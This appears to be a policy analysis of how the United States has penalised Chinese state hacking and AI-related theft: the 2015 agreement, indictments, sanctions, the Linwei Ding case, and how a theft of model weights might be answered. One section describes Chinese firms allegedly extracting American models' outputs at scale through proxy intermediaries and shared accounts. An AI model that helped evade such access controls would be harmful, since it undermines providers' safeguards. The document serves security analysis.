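Carlin's claim is plausible because the Sony sanctions came only two weeks after the public accusation. They showed Chinese officials that the United States would do more than charge individual hackers, so its threat against Chinese companies later that year may have seemed more credible. But Carlin had helped to run the policy he was praising, and the article gives no evidence of what Chinese leaders were thinking. Sanctioning North Korea also did the United States almost no harm, so a Chinese official could reasonably have doubted that it would treat a major trading partner the same way.

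### How long China kept its promise

American officials did not formally accuse China of breaking the promise until December 2018. Hinck and Maurer explain that the promise was narrow, and that earlier charges concerned either spying without hacking or hacking that had ended before September 2015. In November 2017, however, prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese company, Boyusec, with stealing trade secrets from Siemens and two other firms through hacking that Hinck and Maurer's own table dates as late as May 2017. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese state, so it could not show that the state had broken the promise.

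The secretaries of state and homeland security used the APT10 indictment of December 2018 to accuse China of breaking the agreement on commercial hacking, and twelve allied governments issued statements of their own. Officials and experts who spoke to NPR two months later, in WNYC's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* (2019), broadly agreed that commercial hacking had dropped after the agreement and then picked up again. Some of the newer hacking may have fallen into a grey area that China did not think the agreement covered.

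The threat of 2015 may have worked even though the hacking later rebounded, because the threat had weakened by then. By the end of 2018 the United States had still not used its cyber sanctions against China over commercial theft. China already faced American tariffs, which Washington justified partly by such theft but also by the trade deficit and China's industrial policies. Goldsmith and Williams point out that mixing these complaints made the link between the penalty and the hacking less clear. Chinese leaders could not expect to escape the tariffs just by stopping the hacking.

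### The dispute over indictments

Goldsmith and Williams called the policy of charging Chinese hackers "a magnificent failure." They accepted that an indictment embarrasses the accused and stops them travelling. But they saw no reason why such small penalties would sway China's leaders when the thefts were worth billions of dollars and gave China a vast store of data on Americans.

They also argued that charges could do harm. A government that announces a huge theft and then punishes almost nobody tells other states that its defences are poor and that it is unable or unwilling to retaliate. Secret retaliation does not change that impression, because other states can't see it.

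Goldsmith and Williams make a strong case that the charges did not stop China. But one of their examples is the theft of guests' passport numbers from the Marriott hotel group. Those numbers would be more useful to an intelligence service than to a rival hotel, so this example is weak evidence of whether China kept a promise on commercial theft. The claim that charges invite more hacking is much harder to support, and they offer no evidence that any state hacked more because it saw an indictment go unenforced. Saying nothing also has risks, since other states may conclude that the United States tolerates the hacking. Goldsmith and Williams judge the policy only on the public record, and allow that it might be working alongside trade measures or secret operations.

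Carlin replied in the NPR report that nobody should expect indictments to work alone. He saw them as groundwork for sanctions and other pressure, and as a source of facts companies could trust when deciding whether to do business in China. John Hultquist of FireEye added that charges gave this information to the hackers' targets and sometimes convinced them that the threat was real. If Western companies then invested less in China, that would eventually hurt its government, though nobody in the report estimated how much.

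In *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, Hinck and Maurer (2019) agreed with critics that charges had not hurt any state enough to make it stop hacking. But they objected to treating deterrence as the only purpose, because charges can also disrupt hacking and help to set international norms.

There is some evidence that charging and naming hackers disrupted their work. Boyusec disbanded within about a month of the charges against its employees, though they may have found similar work elsewhere. After the United States, Britain and the Netherlands named several GRU officers in October 2018, an investigative group used the names to find a vehicle register that listed 305 apparent GRU personnel. A secret service has to spend time and money recovering from such an exposure. But Hinck and Maurer acknowledged that nobody had followed up on most of the accused to see whether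 they had stopped hacking for the state. They also expected each new indictment to have less diplomatic effect than the one before, as governments got used to them.

The evidence on norms is weaker. G20 leaders endorsed the ban on commercial espionage in 2015, but Machtiger notes that later American indictments describe much more of it. Allies have often joined American accusations without copying American prosecutions. German prosecutors obtained an arrest warrant for a GRU officer over the hacking of their parliament, but Swedish prosecutors dropped a case against GRU hackers because the hackers had acted for the Russian government.

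Naming a culprit can provoke more hacking. Hinck and Maurer describe how, when international bodies investigated doping by Russian athletes and the poisoning in Britain of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, Russia's GRU hacked the investigators to discredit them.

### Studies of indictments and sanctions

Nguyen's UCLA doctoral dissertation, *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (2022), makes the fullest case that charges can deter hackers even if nobody arrests them. It examines "bare" indictments, which name people in countries that have no extradition treaty with the United States. Nguyen argues that these indictments work by labelling the accused, and by extension the state, as criminal outcasts. The dissertation compares cases from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and sorts the hackers by motive. Nguyen concludes that the label tends to deter those who want status, because it takes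 that status away. It can also outweigh the appeal of hacking for thrills, but it tends not to deter those who hack for profit.

Nguyen acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proved that the indictments caused any fall in attacks. Case studies of four countries can show how charges might work, but they can't easily separate the effect of charges from that of sanctions or diplomacy. Researchers also have to infer hackers' motives largely from what the hackers did, which makes it easy to decide afterward that those who stopped must have cared about status. An intelligence service that seeks another government's secrets does not fit any of the three motives well, because it wants information, which an indictment does not take away.

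Delay may further weaken the deterrent effect of charges. CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace* finds that the October 2020 indictment of six GRU officers came about three years, on average, after the acts it described. The article suggests that a state that expects a penalty to take that long may prefer a bigger operation to a quick, modest one. It bases this thought experiment on one indictment and does not test it. The article also quotes James Lewis of CSIS as saying that Russia regularly warns its hackers not to travel abroad after an indictment. If so, Russia takes the risk of arrest seriously but responds by keeping its hackers at home, where they can go on working.

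Research on sanctions relies mostly on expert opinion. In September 2025 RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, brought together current and former officials from Britain, the United States and the European Union, along with researchers and industry specialists, to assess how well cyber sanctions work. According to Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”*, they thought sanctions worked best against the businesses that hackers depend on, such as hosting companies, technology suppliers and services that disguise cryptocurrency payments. They found that asset freezes and travel bans largely failed to deter intelligence officers, and that sanctions were much less effective when they came late or from one country alone.

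The group's clearest example was North Korea, whose hackers still steal cryptocurrency but struggle to turn it into money they can spend. This is weak evidence about espionage, because spies can use stolen documents without converting them into money. People who have worked on sanctions can share their experience at a meeting, but that can't establish what the targets would have done without sanctions. Some of those present had also worked for the governments whose policies they were judging.

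Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, looked at deterrence more broadly and found it unclear whether it had made attacks less frequent, smaller or less severe. The RUSI report drew on a rapid review of existing research and consultations with experts. Researchers also have few penalties to study. Third Way's *Unpacking US Cyber Sanctions* notes that the United States has sanctioned few hackers relative to the number of incidents, and that most of those sanctioned have links to a state and live where American authorities can hardly reach them. By the end of 2020, the United States had imposed cyber sanctions 35 times, on more than 300 people and organisations.

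### A rough estimate of the risk of being charged

The 15 indictments Machtiger counts amount to roughly one for every ten of the 155 suspected state operations from 2005 to 2020.

The true chance that an operation leads to charges could be higher than this, since some indictments cover several operations, or lower, because the 155 exclude operations that nobody discovered or made public. The two counts also do not match exactly in time. One of the 15 indictments dates from May 2021, and prosecutors may yet bring charges over other operations on the list. The figure averages across countries and victims that the United States treats very differently, and it does not count sanctions, expulsions or secret retaliation.

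The figure is still useful for estimating how large a penalty would have to be. In the earlier invented example of deterrence, success was worth 100 to the attacker and the expected penalty had to exceed 48. The table divides 48 by the chance of charges to get the required penalty under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of charges | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 155 operations led to charges | 9.7% | 496 |
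| Each indictment covered three operations, so 45 of 155 did | 29% | 165 |
| Only half of all operations are known, so 15 of 310 did | 4.8% | 992 |

Even under the assumption least favourable to the attacker, the penalty has to be more than one and a half times the whole gain from a successful operation. Suppose that an indictment of officers who never leave their country counts as a penalty of 5 to their government. At a 9.7 percent chance, the expected penalty is about 0.5. If charges followed every operation, it would still be only 5, far short of 48. More indictments would therefore make little difference to the state unless a heavier penalty came with them.

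In September 2015, by contrast, Chinese leaders faced the prospect of sanctions on state-owned companies and a spoiled state visit, both within weeks. If they valued that penalty at 100 and thought it 60 percent likely, the expected penalty was 60, which is enough in this example. These numbers are invented too, but they show how one credible threat could achieve more than years of indictments.

A criminal charge may deter a contractor but not the ministry that hired him. The contractor earns a salary or a fee rather than the full value of the secrets he steals, and he may care a great deal about being able to travel.

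### Hacking after later penalties

Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, did not become noticeably more cautious after the United States sanctioned it in December 2016. In 2017 it targeted more than 100 people in Emmanuel Macron's political party in France, apparently hoping to repeat what it had done to the Democrats. It also released the NotPetya malware that year. In April 2018 four of its officers flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports to break into the wireless network of the international chemical weapons watchdog. Dutch intelligence officers caught them in a hotel car park with their equipment in a rented car, Machtiger recounts.

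Most of these victims were outside the United States, so American sanctions might have made Russia more careful only about American targets. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of other US actions. Before the 2018 midterm elections, for example, US Cyber Command messaged Russian operatives directly to tell them it had identified them, according to press reports cited by CSIS.

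The evidence on botnets is more exact because researchers can count the infected devices. The American operation against the KV botnet in December 2023 largely disabled its main section, which Chinese hackers used to move data covertly. But it left another section, JDY, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems. *KV-botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs, a research team at the network company Lumen, reports that JDY went silent for only about fifteen days after the team exposed the network.

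JDY then grew from about 650 devices in January 2024 to more than 1,500 in 2026, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. January 2024 was its low point, so some of that growth was recovery. It also became harder to disable, because it once consisted entirely of two models of Cisco router and now includes equipment from many manufacturers. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to networks of the US military and associated organisations. Uren describes a cycle in which the United States discovers and disrupts a network, then China rebuilds it and resumes hacking.

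Spying on civilian agencies continued as well. The intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department that came to light in late 2026 happened after the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng for breaching its own computers. If Chinese hackers were responsible, as American officials think most likely, the sanctions did not keep them out of other agencies. The sanctions may have made some contractors turn down such work, but nobody has published evidence of this.

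### Whether companies gained more protection than agencies

If the American rule against commercial espionage had changed China's behaviour, intrusions at companies should have fallen further than intrusions at government agencies. FireEye's figures can't show whether this happened, because the company reported a decline across private and public organisations together, without separate counts. Machtiger's breakdown of the 155 operations can't show it either, because it is by country, not by type of victim.

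The strongest evidence that companies gained more than government agencies is that China publicly promised not to steal from companies after the United States threatened sanctions, but has made no such promise about spying on the American government. However, the United States never demanded one. It has also imposed so few open penalties for spying on agencies alone that their effect is mostly untested.

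Events at the time also suggest that the type of information mattered more than who held it. While FireEye's count was falling, Chinese hackers were copying personnel and background files at OPM, and hackers stole data from Anthem, a private company. If the Chinese state was behind the Anthem theft, the charges of May 2014 did not protect a company that held data Chinese spies wanted. American pressure may have made China more cautious about stealing designs and business plans for its own companies, but there is no sign that it protected private companies from political espionage.

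## Penalties so far for taking AI technology from American companies

The nearest precedents for punishing a theft of model weights are an engineer's theft of Google's plans for AI supercomputers and Chinese companies' mass copying of American models' output. Neither case involved a state's hackers breaking in and taking weights. The penalties have been light, although the American rule would lead one to expect a penalty because the victims were companies and the motives were largely commercial.

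### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account, so he did not have to hack anything. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The alleged trade secrets were in 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

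Those documents described the machines on which Google trains and runs large models. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's AI chips, its graphics processor systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. It does not mention model weights. A rival with these plans could build a better data centre but would still have to train its own model.

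The order of events later decided half the case.

| Date | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Began copying files |
| June 2022 | Discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up |
| Early 2023 | Began founding his own AI company in China |
| April 2023 | Uploaded the last of the files |
| September to December 2023 | Showed interest in working with Chinese government bodies, and applied for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai |
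| December 2023 | Downloaded the files to his own computer, then resigned |

Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The authorities arrested him in March 2024. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. In February 2025 they replaced these with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

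### Why the economic espionage counts fell

Seven months later the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of economic espionage but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage, unlike theft, requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that he would.

Someone who steals entirely on his own initiative can still commit economic espionage, as long as he intends a foreign government to benefit. Before the trial, Ding argued that the law could not apply to him because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Chhabria rejected that argument because the law contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported.

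Prosecutors struggled to prove that Ding had that intention at the time of the theft. They had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese government bodies came from autumn 2023. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. The December download came after the evidence of intent, but Chhabria said prosecutors had not argued at trial that the download was a theft. Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned all along to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese government, and that the uploads and the download were one continuing crime.

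The judge also doubted that the autumn evidence was sufficient. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying in his ruling that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, the judge said, Ding had developed an intention to "make money off the Chinese government."

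This second point is more open to dispute. Prosecutors had presented evidence that Ding wanted to help two government-controlled bodies develop a supercomputer and custom chips. A supplier can intend both to profit from a customer and to benefit that customer, so the jury's reading was plausible. The Justice Department is appealing.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* described the ruling as a finding that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China. That overstates what they had to prove, but it explains why the case is a poor guide to state hacking. If prosecutors could show that a hacker took orders from the Ministry of State Security, they would have little trouble showing whom he meant to benefit, but they would have difficulty arresting him.

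### A sentence of just under a year

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Each of the seven theft counts carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

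Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he had intended to cause it financial harm, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Google could still use its files, but a company that loses a trade secret loses its lead over whoever receives it. That loss is hard to measure if the recipient has not yet built anything. Ding is appealing his conviction, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

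American courts have punished other engineers more severely. The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes the case of Chenguang Gong, who stole designs for sensors that detect missile launches and help fighter pilots evade heat-seeking missiles. The court sentenced him to 46 months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution. The secrets had a direct military use, which may explain much of the difference.

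### Sanctions on Ding's company and its investors

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four entities belonging to or connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that also runs a programme for start-ups. Ding had applied to the programme citing his experience with Google's internal systems, and MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

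The department used the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which became law on 5 January 2023 and requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023) explains that the president must sanction any foreigner whom the report identifies as having knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets from "U.S. persons," which include American companies. The theft must be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The act also covers those who provide significant support for such a theft.

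The act does not require a link to a foreign government, so the State Department could use it two months after the judge found that prosecutors had not proved one. It also covers theft by an insider, whereas Obama's sanctions order of 2015 dealt with hacking. But the act has a starting date, and the department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from theft on or after 5 January 2023. Ding had begun copying files eight months earlier, so the finding presumably rests on his uploads in early 2023, the December download or the company's later use of the files.

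The Treasury's sanctions office published the entries the same day. For MiraclePlus's two funds and a related partnership, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out five measures:

- a freeze on their property and a ban on all transactions with them, except importing goods;
- a limit of $10 million on American banks' loans to each of them in any 12 months, with some exceptions;
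- a ban on foreign exchange transactions under US jurisdiction;
- a ban on bank transfers under US jurisdiction;
- a ban on Americans buying significant amounts of their shares or debt.

The first measure makes most of the others redundant. Certain wind-down transactions may continue until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

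Both funds' names in the notice also include "RMB", which means they hold Chinese currency. They probably raised most of their money in China, which would limit their losses from the sanctions. But the sanctions punish an investor for backing a company built on stolen secrets, and that could make other Chinese venture firms ask founders more questions about where their technology came from. This kind of pressure doesn't work on an intelligence service, because it has no investors.

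The State Department had used the act only once before. In February 2026 it sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, along with his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, for brokering trade secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero trades in ways to exploit software flaws.

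China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the October sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's progress in AI came from long investment in research and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to an Associated Press story that ChinaTechNews carried as *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). Washington imposed the sanctions during its trade truce with Beijing, but they targeted a start-up and its backers, which China has much less reason to defend than its main intelligence service.

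### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without anyone copying the teacher's weights.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of requests.

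American AI companies restrict access from some countries and forbid this use in their terms. The Chinese companies allegedly got around these restrictions by sending requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations," which hid where the requests came from. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, they allegedly switched to another automatically.

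The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." This is a much weaker accusation than those American officials made over SolarWinds or the Exchange attacks, since a government can know about something without ordering or helping it. It also isn't an accusation that China broke its 2015 promise.

Some of the details are also doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The dates or the lists must contain mistakes, although these do not disprove the wider accusation.

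Two months before the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that built their models on "theft." A day later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without detection. Fedasiuk (2026) describes both statements in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* and argues that the United States should punish the fraud but not distillation itself. Every AI laboratory uses the technique, and anyone who can see a model's answers can turn them into training data, so a ban would be unenforceable.

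The advisory imposed no penalty. Its three main recommendations were that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another. The sanctions that followed in October did not include any of the six companies. ChinaTechNews reported that Washington had by then ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek, but American officials also have security reasons for keeping Chinese models off government systems, so the ban may not have been a penalty for distillation.

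The law used against Zhisuan may be hard to apply to distillation because it requires the theft of a trade secret. A company that sells its model's answers to millions of customers would struggle to argue that those answers are secret, though it has a stronger case for reasoning that it hides from users. The current sanctions order may be easier to apply, because its clause on unauthorised access does not mention trade secrets, and the advisory says that the Chinese companies used their intermediaries to gain "unauthorized access." The Treasury would still have to find a significant threat and treat a customer who lies about his identity as an intruder.

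### How the penalties compare with what was taken

Ding owes less than $200,000 in fines and restitution, about a quarter of one percent of the $78 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4. The comparison is rough because Ding took plans for computers, not a trained model. His lawyers argued that the notes were worth little on their own, that Google had already published much of the technology in patents, and that the value came from Google's investment, but Ding thought the plans valuable enough to build a company on.

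Even the maximum fines would have been modest. At $250,000 for each theft count, Ding could have paid up to $1.75 million. The economic espionage counts could have added as much as $35 million more, still less than half the reported cost of GPT-4. For an engineer, prison and the end of a career at Google matter more than the fine. Unlike a hacker in Shanghai, an employee in California also has good reason to expect arrest if his employer catches him.

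The gain from distillation is harder to value, and the two main accounts disagree about its size. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens the time needed to build a leading model. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data taken from American models. Fedasiuk instead attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek trained the model by trial and error, and expects that stopping the copying would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. Even on his account, the copying saved the companies work that American firms had paid for, while the advisory did little more than embarrass them and, if its recommendations work, reduce their access.

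## How theft of model weights held by the government might be answered

Ding and the Chinese AI companies took their material from American firms, so officials could treat the loss as commercial. If a state copied model weights from a federal computer, the case would be harder, because the weights might belong to a company or to the government, and the state might want them for an army, an intelligence service or a rival AI laboratory.

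### Who owns the weights and who stores them

American companies own nearly all the leading American models and keep the weights on servers that they run or rent. Federal agencies mostly use these models without holding the weights. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). But an agency can test a model over a connection to the company's servers, without receiving the weights. It can also lose that access quickly. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

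The best-documented case of a company's weights on a government system is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, now on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. Researchers at Los Alamos share the machine with two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. An OpenAI representative had brought the weights there in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. In the article, a staff member recalled how quickly people had come to depend on the model.

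By late 2026 o3 was well behind the leading models, so a thief would gain little from that copy. A newer model would be worth more, and so would one that a laboratory had trained further on classified data, because its weights might reveal some of that data.

No federal agency has publicly said that it owns the weights of a leading model. National laboratories train their own scientific models, but these do not compete with the best models from private companies. Government ownership would matter far more if Washington took over developing advanced AI or funded a national project, as some writers have proposed or predicted.

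### Which laws would apply

The table applies the laws and orders that the United States has used or could use against state hackers to each arrangement.

| Legal basis | Company's weights on its own systems | Company's weights on government systems | Weights the government owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | Applies | Applies if the company kept them secret | Arguable, apparently untested |
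| Trade secret theft (section 1832) | Applies | Probably applies | Doubtful |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Applies | Applies, with extra offences for agency computers | Same as for a company's weights there |
| Espionage Act | Only if they count as national defence information | Likely if classified | Likely if classified |
| Sanctions order, access clause | Applies if the threat is significant | Same | Same |
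| Sanctions order, theft clause | Applies with a commercial motive or private gain | Same | Arguable, with the same motive |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Applies if the theft and the threat are significant | Same | Probably does not apply |

Trade secret law is the least certain basis for prosecution. It defines the owner of a secret as the "person or entity" with title to it or a licence to use it, which seems broad enough to include a federal agency. An agency could easily prove that it had kept classified weights secret. It would also have to show that the weights had economic value because others did not have them. That should be possible even if the government never sold the model, since anyone with the weights and enough chips could sell access to it. Prosecutors would still be asking a court to treat the government as a victim under a law that Congress wrote mainly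 to protect companies.

Ordinary trade secret theft is harder to charge because section 1832 covers only secrets related to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce. A model that the government built solely for its own use would probably not qualify. Prosecutors might instead use the law against stealing government property, which carries up to ten years in prison, but courts have disagreed about whether it protects information that a thief merely copies.

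The 2022 act that the State Department used against Ding's company protects the trade secrets of "U.S. persons." OpenAI is a U.S. person wherever its weights are stored, but the federal government probably isn't. The current sanctions order lists computers belonging to the United States separately from those belonging to Americans, which suggests that its drafters, at least, didn't consider the government a U.S. person.

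None of these gaps would prevent a response. The Treasury could use the access clause regardless of who owned the weights or why the thief wanted them, and it would have little difficulty calling the theft of a leading model a significant threat. Prosecutors could charge computer crimes in every case. Officials would have the power to act, as they had the power to charge hackers over the personnel files, and would have to decide whether to use it.

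Whether the diplomatic rule against commercial espionage applies depends on who benefits from the theft. If China copied a government-owned model and gave it to a Chinese AI company to sell, the United States could say that China had broken its 2015 promise. The promise would not cover a theft from OpenAI's own servers if China gave the model only to its army. In practice, Washington has paid more attention to who the victim was than to who benefited, so it would probably respond more firmly to the theft from OpenAI.

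### Why Washington might hold back

A theft from a federal laboratory would closely resemble political espionage. The copy at Los Alamos helps scientists do weapons research, and spies have long tried to learn how rivals do such research. American agencies would presumably take the weights of a Chinese military model if they could, just as Hayden would have taken China's personnel files. They have less reason to steal the models that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish, but the models that matter most to an intelligence service are unpublished.

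The need for secrecy would also discourage a public response, because officials might have to reveal how a classified network had failed, what the model could do and how they knew who had taken it. When the personnel files were stolen, the government at least had to tell millions of people that it had lost their data. If hackers copied government-owned weights, officials would have no customers or employees to notify and could keep the theft secret. A foreign state that expected them to do so would think a penalty unlikely.

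A company that owned the weights might press the government to act, or it might prefer to have the theft handled quietly, particularly if it had supplied the model under a government contract and hoped to win another.

The nearest precedent for the theft of a secret digital capability from an American agency is the Shadow Brokers case. In 2016 and 2017, a group using that name published hacking tools that experts widely believe came from the NSA. North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world, and Russian hackers used the same one in NotPetya. American prosecutors later charged people over both attacks, but they have never publicly charged anyone as a member of the Shadow Brokers. The United States has thus penalized the use of a stolen tool against companies and hospitals, but it has not publicly penalized anyone for the theft itself. Officials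 may not know who the group was, so the case doesn't prove that they chose restraint.

### Why Washington might punish the theft

A thief can run stolen weights as a working model, whereas the files taken in earlier cases, such as personnel records, only held information. The model could help an army write software, analyse intelligence or find flaws in other countries' networks. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that the thief could also run it without some of its developer's safety mechanisms and without any supervision.

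American officials have begun to treat model weights more like military equipment. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that government action that month took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. An administration willing to restrict an American company's models in this way would find it hard to describe the theft of a similar model as routine spying.

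In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the theft of model weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison conveys the size of the loss, but the history of the bomb is poor evidence that a penalty would follow. Soviet spies stole the bomb's design from Los Alamos. The United States executed two members of a Soviet spy ring and imprisoned others, but it imposed no separate penalty on the Soviet Union. It never charged Theodore Hall, a physicist who had passed on bomb secrets, because the evidence against him came from decoded Soviet messages that it wanted to keep secret.

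More recent cases offer better support, since the United States imposed sanctions after both SolarWinds and the breach of the Treasury. SolarWinds is the weaker precedent for weights because it burdened thousands of private organisations, which a careful theft from one laboratory would not do. The Treasury breach is a closer precedent, but the United States sanctioned only one hacker for it.

A penalty would be most likely if a company still owned the stolen weights. The administration could then describe the theft as an attack on American industry, with a named victim and a dollar value, even though the weights had been taken from a federal machine. That would be harder to do for a model the government had built for itself. Government ownership of the weights may therefore lower the chance of a penalty more than storing a company's weights on government systems would.

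If China stole the weights during a trade truce, past cases suggest that the United States would charge individual hackers or sanction a contractor, months or years later. The Chinese state would have been using the model in the meantime.

### How well companies and agencies protect their secrets

If no likely penalty matches the gain from stealing model weights, the United States has to prevent the theft. RAND defines five security levels for model weights, each by the strongest attacker that the defences could probably stop. The attackers' budgets in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

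| Level | Attacker | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | A capable professional working for several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

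Anthropic objects to the exact rating more than to the conclusion. In an August risk report, it had written that attacks by states using unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no leading developer could yet withstand them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the leading companies at roughly level 3.

Small attackers have broken into AI companies too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Copying a company's weights takes much more than breaking into its systems, but a break-in is often the first step.

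Whether government systems are safer depends on the system. Foreign hackers have repeatedly entered unclassified federal networks. QTFY's intrusions at Energy Department laboratories came closest to Los Alamos, also part of the department, but no public evidence suggests the group reached a classified network like Venado's.

Classified networks appear to have done better against remote hackers, partly because they have no ordinary connection to the internet. But in 2008 malware from a foreign intelligence service entered the Pentagon's classified network on a removable drive, and in 2013 Snowden copied NSA secrets and carried them out. A leading model's weights are so large that copying them this way would be slower and easier to notice. The public record makes classified networks look more secure than they are, because the government can keep quiet about a breach that nobody outside would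 notice.

Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record is imperfect, but thinks no one else can protect model weights, because only the government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's experience of other states' methods. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably steal a highly advanced model's weights from a private company if it made the theft its top priority, even after a crash security programme. The expert said that reducing the chance of theft to "single digits" would more or less require a government project.

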